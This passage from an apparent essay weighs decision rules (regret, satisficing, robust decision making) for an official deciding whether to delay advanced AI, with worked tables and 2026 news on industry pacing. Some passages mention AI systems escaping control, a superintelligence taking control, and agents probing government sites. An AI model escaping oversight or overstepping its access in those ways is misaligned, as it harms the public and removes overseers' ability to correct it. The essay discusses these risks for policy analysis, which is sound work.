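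So they added a "safety valve", which relaxes the target whenever the annual cost exceeds 1% of a region's output. The revised policy failed in far fewer scenarios. In its worst scenario, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics, but the best alternative did badly there too.

The safety valve did poorly in 51 (about 2%) of the 2,278 scenarios that Lempert and colleagues kept. They calculated that a decision-maker should prefer the best alternative only if she thought each of those 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 18%. She only has to judge whether the group is that likely, without assigning a probability to each scenario.

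This is simpler, but the calculation treats all scenarios within each group as equally likely. Lempert and colleagues say analysts could use other weights, but the official couldn't choose such weights for her three estimates.

The method also depends on the model covering a wide enough range of futures. To test this, Lempert's team asked a panel of RAND colleagues to think of surprises. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. None of these greatly weakened the case for the safety valve. The team admits that with more time, or more freedom to change the model, the panel could probably have found one that did.

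### Regret

To compare policies, Lempert and colleagues use regret, which measures how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy available there:

regret of a policy = value of the best policy in that scenario − value of the policy chosen

A simple way to use regret is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, described this rule as a practical guide for people who are vague about their probabilities. Robust decision making uses regret more flexibly, but Savage's rule is easier to apply to the official's three estimates of delay.

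Suppose she has a third policy, which is to prepare the means to delay AI but use them only if a warning comes. She might register large collections of chips and draft emergency powers. Preparing lowers the policy's value by 0.1. If Estimate 1 is right, a warning comes 60% of the time, so the policy is worth 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.56. If Estimate 2 or 3 is right, no warning comes and the policy is worth −0.1.

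| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| No delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Preparation | 0.56 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.54 |

Her regret is 1.3 if she delays and Estimate 3 is right, and 1.1 if she doesn't delay and Estimate 1 is right. If she prepares, her regret is never more than 0.54, so by Savage's rule she should prepare.

The maximality rule does not favor preparation over the alternatives. Preparation is better than no delay on Estimate 1 but worse on the other two estimates, so neither option ranks above the other. The same is true of preparation and delay. The regret rule favors preparation only because it adds the principle that one should avoid falling far behind the best choice. That principle may be sensible for an official to adopt, but it isn't evidence that preparing has better total consequences.

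The regret rule avoids one fault of the worst-case rule. It compares policies within each scenario, so the chance of takeover without delay makes no difference.

It has a different fault, which is that its recommendation depends on which policies are on the list. Without preparation, no delay wins because its largest regret is 1.1, compared with 1.3 for delay. A stricter delay worth 1.5, −0.6 and −2.5 on the three estimates would not be chosen, since its largest regret is 2.5, but adding it to the list raises the best result on Estimate 1 from 1.1 to 1.5. The largest regret of no delay then rises to 1.5, while that of the original delay stays at 1.3, so the original delay wins. An adviser could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a policy that she knows everyone will reject.

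The rule also favours hedging even when the warning is useless. Suppose the warning comes 60% of the time whichever estimate is right. Preparation is then worth 0.56, −0.28 and −0.88. Its largest regret is 0.88, which is still lower than that of either delay or no delay. But the official could do better by 0.1 on every estimate by choosing at random, with a 60% chance of delay, and not preparing.

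### A fourth scenario

The table leaves out other uses of registers of chips and emergency powers. We can add a scenario in which a leader uses them to take control of AI for himself. In that scenario, preparation is worth −2, delay −0.3 and no delay 0.

| | Largest regret before | Regret in the new scenario | Largest regret now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| No delay | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
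| Preparation | 0.54 | 2 | 2 |

The no-delay option now ranks first, and preparation has fallen from first to last. The ranking changed because someone thought of another thing that could happen, while the original estimates stayed the same.

The last step of robust decision making softens this result. The official works out how likely the misuse would have to be for preparation to lose its advantage over no delay. If she weights her three original estimates equally, preparation is worth 0.12 on average and remains better than no delay unless the chance of misuse is above about 5.7%. Whether the chance is that high is a much more useful question for a legislature than whether misuse is conceivable.

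The threshold still depends on the weights. If Estimate 1 gets half the total weight among the original three, the threshold rises to about 10%. If it gets 15% or less, preparing isn't worth its cost even when misuse is impossible. The method therefore narrows the official's problem to how likely misuse is and how much weight Estimate 1 should get, but it doesn't answer either question.

DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness predicts this kind of reversal. A defender of the method can answer that its fourth step is meant to find such scenarios before anyone acts, and that an official searching for failures would probably think of misuse. She probably would, but after adding it to her list, she could not tell whether the next addition would restore the original ranking.

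### Doing well enough

Robust decision making is often described as a search for policies that do well enough in most scenarios. Decision theorists call choosing a good enough option "satisficing", a term from the economist Herbert Simon. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether philosophers can justify satisficing as a rule for deciding under deep uncertainty.

For them, the main attraction comes from the objection that a policy that is ideal on someone's best guess could be disastrous on other probability assignments that the evidence doesn't rule out. Like Lewis, they also object to the maximality rule because it gives a single assignment too much power.

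Their defence treats each probability assignment as a voter. An older proposal, Martin Starr's domain criterion of 1966, in effect gives each voter one vote for its favourite policy, so similar policies can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two similar mixtures, they get 30% each and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter can vote for every policy it finds acceptable, so the two mixtures don't take votes from each other. Likewise, listing both a six-month and an eight-month pause shouldn't help the case for no pause.

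Someone still has to say what counts as acceptable. The official's choice depends heavily on this, as a count of votes from her three original estimates shows:

| What counts as acceptable | Delay | No delay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value of at least −0.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A value of at least 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A value of at least 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A regret of at most 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

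A cautious official who wants to avoid harm ends up with the no-delay option, or with a tie between it and preparation. An ambitious official rules out the no-delay option first. Lempert and colleagues define a robust policy as one with small regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to define what is satisfactory. They have found no guidance on how small the regret must be, and presume that decision-makers set the limit themselves.

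Approval voting is at least less sensitive to the misuse scenario. If that scenario also gets a vote, and a regret of 0.6 is acceptable, three of the four voters approve each policy. Preparation loses its lead, but it ties with the other policies rather than coming last.

A deeper problem with counting votes is that the official has to decide which estimates count as separate voters. Delay is best on one of her three estimates, and no delay is best on the other two. But she could replace Estimate 1 with three versions that put the value of an AI-run future at 19%, 20% and 21% of the value of a human-run one. Delay would then be best on three estimates out of five.

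To avoid this, she needs a way to measure how much of the range each estimate represents, and such a measure looks very much like a probability. Suppose she assigns half the measure to an estimate that makes takeover 10% likely and half to one that makes it 30% likely. If she treats those shares as her confidence in the two estimates, her credence in takeover is 20%, which is the kind of single number the method was supposed to avoid.

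Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence. If the evidence is so poor that the right response is a range of probability assignments, then no single assignment in the range is correct, so a measure over them can't be the probability that each is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this is. Writers on robust decision making often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The defence also doesn't work for someone who counts scenarios instead of probability assignments, since exactly one scenario will come true.

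### Heuristics for people who can't foresee the consequences

Perhaps robust decision making doesn't need to include an account of what makes a policy right. Moral philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness from a procedure for deciding, and a good procedure can be much simpler than the standard. A chess player can't calculate every line of play, but she may do well by controlling the centre of the board.

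Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, use a similar distinction to deal with cluelessness in ordinary life. They address the worries that people who can't foresee the long-run effects of their decisions will be paralysed, and that trying to work those effects out would demand too much of them. They respond by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person decides, from substantive rationality, which concerns what she chooses. A person can be rational in following a simple rule, or heuristic, even if it ignores the effects that matter most.

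*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a piece published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses how this applies to organisations. In its example, planners test designs for a flood wall against many futures, use the results to think of new designs, and repeat until they understand the trade-offs. Someone can value this as a procedure without believing that regret determines which wall is right. For the official, the main benefit would be that searching for failures made her think of misuse.

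But people need a reason to rely on a procedure. The chess player's rule has succeeded in millions of games. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* considers the claim that following common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results, and asks why success on a small scale should carry over to the very long run. Even if a rule against deceiving people has served everyone well for centuries, that may be little evidence about its effects in a million years.

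Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the same difficulty is worse for robust decision making. They point out that it is a recent tool for decisions whose effects will take generations to appear, so nobody has been able to check its long-run record. Evidence that older methods failed doesn't show that this one will succeed. Their earlier defence of heuristics concerned everyday decisions, where people need heuristics to get through the day. An official deciding about AI has time to think and isn't making an everyday decision.

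### Keeping options open

A natural response is to learn more before committing to either policy. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". It can be large when a decision is hard to undo, and robust decision making relies on it whenever planners wait for a signal before changing course.

Preparation, for example, has this benefit only if a warning comes in time and the official's successors act on it. On Estimate 1, preparation is worth 1.1 times the chance of a timely warning, minus the 0.1 lost by preparing, so it does good only if that chance is above about 9%.

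The kind of warning matters more. Estimates 1 and 3 disagree about whether delay lowers the chance of takeover, and officials could get evidence on that by watching whether safety research or careless developers were catching up. Estimates 1 and 2 agree about the risk and disagree only about how good an AI-run future would be, so an alarm in a data centre could not show which is right. If the warning comes as often on Estimate 2 as on Estimate 1, preparation is worth −0.28 on Estimate 2 instead of −0.1. Preparation still has the smallest regret of the three original policies, but part of the apparent benefit of learning came from an assumption about what people can learn.

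Research has the same limit. It can improve forecasts of what a delay would do within a few decades, and officials have good ordinary reasons to fund that. But DiGiovanni's example of a research programme that leads to a safe project instead of a risky one showed that such research needn't be better on impartial grounds.

Waiting isn't neutral either, because an official who wants to know more before deciding must either let AI arrive on schedule or slow it in the meantime, which is itself a choice to delay. Supporters of slowing down can argue that their mistake is easier to correct, since a government can end a pause next year but can't recall a superintelligence that has taken control. This is a good reason to take special care before launch, but ending a pause wouldn't undo all the harm it caused. People would have died waiting for a cure, and a careful developer might not recover its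 lead.

Staying flexible can also close off options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every problem to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some challenges arrive before it does and some opportunities disappear early. Its examples include agreements to share power after AI surpasses people, and work on these has to start before the rapid change begins. An official who waits until then to commit may lose the chance to make one.

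Lempert and colleagues add two warnings about adaptive policies. The first is that politicians may promise to respond to future evidence because they want someone else to make the hard choice. The second is that inflexibility sometimes works. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who plainly can't swerve has the advantage. Similarly, a government that says it might resume AI development at any time may find it harder to persuade a rival to stop.

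The option also passes to whoever holds office next. Information can't hurt a lone decision-maker with settled credences if she gets it without giving anything up and uses it well. But a government that builds emergency powers is choosing for a successor who may want something else. The fourth scenario therefore counts heavily against preparation, and less against policies that give nobody new powers.

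### How analysts approach AI

Recent work on AI policy uses many of these ideas, though usually without the computer searches. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed for RAND what people can learn from forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

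Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. In one large survey, the experts' median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same experts gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. Different definitions explain some of this spread, but people with similar training who look at the same data also disagree.

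Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to set a date to plan around. Military planners plan for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and needs preparation. The report recommends the same approach to AI, with triggers set in advance for reconsidering a plan, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

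Both can be checked, at least roughly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure isn't a clean measure of automation. Still, it suggests that an agency reviewing the matter once a year could miss most of the change.

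The report also notes that an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether her policy would change that chance. Likewise, in the invented example of delay, knowing the starting risk of takeover revealed little about whether delay would change it. Forecasters could help more by estimating what would happen with and without a particular policy.

Sarma and colleagues expect that planning for hard scenarios will often produce tools that are useful in easier ones. That is often true of hospitals and computer security, but it is less safe to assume about emergency powers over AI, for the reason given in the fourth scenario. Sarma and colleagues don't say which values officials should adopt, so two readers could accept all of their advice and still disagree about whether AI should come sooner.

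*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a firmer position. It describes what they consider the median outcome, without assigning numerical probabilities. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades and advises governments to improve resilience and promote diffusion, the spread of AI into wider use.

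Resilience is the ability to absorb harm from any source. A government can support better defences against cyberattacks without deciding which danger is greatest, because those defences help against criminals, hostile states and AI systems that escape control. The essay also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. It argues that drastic measures meant to keep superintelligence under control would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

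That last argument appeals to regret but considers only the regret from taking drastic measures. If AI isn't normal, the regret from having skipped them could be larger still. Resilience has a better claim to be a robust choice. If it were worth 0.1 on each of the official's estimates, it would beat doing nothing even under the maximality rule. But she could adopt it with or without delay, so it wouldn't help her decide whether to delay. Promoting diffusion doesn't settle that either, because a government could help hospitals use existing AI while slowing the training of more powerful systems.

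### The dispute over pace in 2026

The choice between faster and slower AI became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to help improve itself across the industry. According to ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

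Evaluators are easy to defend without any view of the distant future, because they produce information that governments can use within months, and a company can send them home if they prove useless. Coordinating the pace of progress is a kind of delay, so it raises the usual disagreements about whether rivals would comply and what people would lose by waiting. The claim about self-improvement is a reason to set up these arrangements quickly, because officials would have less time to react later, but it doesn't by itself show that a slower arrival of advanced AI is better in the long run.

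Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause is close to what Lempert and colleagues recommend because it had a visible signal, a response and a condition for ending the response. It was based on harm that people had already observed. OpenAI itself judges when the condition has been met, which is an obvious weakness.

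President Trump opposed a general slowdown. He promised never to stifle AI and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*; CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). The complaint that a slowdown would stifle AI is also mostly about the near term, since it concerns progress that people would otherwise enjoy soon. A later government could reverse his policy if it had the means to slow AI and the systems it wanted to slow hadn't already escaped control.

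Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that he pointed out that Meta had delayed a model itself. If companies reliably delayed models when they found a danger, governments would have less reason to impose a common pace. Outsiders can check whether companies do this over the next few years.

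Warnings of extinction are harder to classify. NDTV (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on leaving the company in September that AI could kill all humans. That risk is a near-term reason for caution if the concern is for the people who would die, and a long-run reason if it is for the generations that would never exist. Someone can act on the near-term reason while admitting that she has no idea about the long-run one.

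Much of this dispute is about questions that evidence could settle within a few years, such as whether evaluators catch serious faults, whether rival companies keep to a common pace, and how much a slowdown would reduce medical progress.

### What a public mandate adds

An official may also have reasons that come from her job. A lawyer should argue her client's case even if she can't tell whether winning it would improve the world. Similarly, an official whose government won an election on a promise to slow AI, or to speed it up, has a reason to carry out that promise even if she doesn't know the total consequences.

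A consequentialist will ask why the promise matters. One answer is that democracies tend to make better decisions because they notice and correct their mistakes. Lempert and colleagues value free speech and regular elections partly because critics expose a government's errors and voters can replace that government. But voters can correct only the mistakes they live to see. If a mandate matters only because democratic decisions have better results, the official can't appeal to it when she is clueless about those results.

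The other answer is that people are entitled to a say in the risks others impose on them, whether or not they choose well. This right gives the official a reason to follow public opinion about AI even if experts think the public is wrong, although most people would want some limit on that.

By the same principle, a national mandate covers little. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the other 96%, so winning an election in the United States can't authorise the government to take that risk on their behalf. People elsewhere could also complain if an American delay kept a cure from them, though delaying a dangerous technology usually imposes less on people than exposing them to it now. Future generations can't consent to either policy. An official can appeal to her mandate when she decides for her own citizens, but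 for everyone else she needs an international agreement or some other justification.

Accountability also depends on future elections. Voters can punish a government for a bad pause at the next election, but they can't punish anyone for a takeover that has ended elections. A four-year mandate is therefore a poor basis for a step that no later government can undo. This objection is strongest against launching a system that might take control, and much weaker against the earlier stages of development, where mistakes can still be corrected.

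Relying on a mandate also means no longer using Savage's rule to make the final choice. Lempert and colleagues note that the rule can be undemocratic, because one person's extreme scenario can determine the result however many people think it absurd. They propose that analysts find the scenarios in which a policy fails and let the people involved decide which of them to bet against. An adviser could tell a legislature that preparing to delay looks better than doing nothing unless misuse is more than about 6% likely, and explain the weights behind that figure. The legislators would then have to judge whether misuse is that likely and defend their judgment to voters.

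They could also make misuse less harmful. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) reports the president's view, but that guardrail offers no protection in the fourth scenario, where the leader is the danger. Suppose emergency powers over AI lapse after a year unless the legislature renews them, and this halves the damage from misuse, from −2 to −1. The largest regret of preparing then falls to 1.0, just below the 1.1 of no delay, and preparation ranks first again. The powers might also have lapsed when a real warning came. If that cut the chance of using them in time from 60% to 50%, preparation would be worth 0.45 on Estimate 1 instead of 0.56, and would still rank first.
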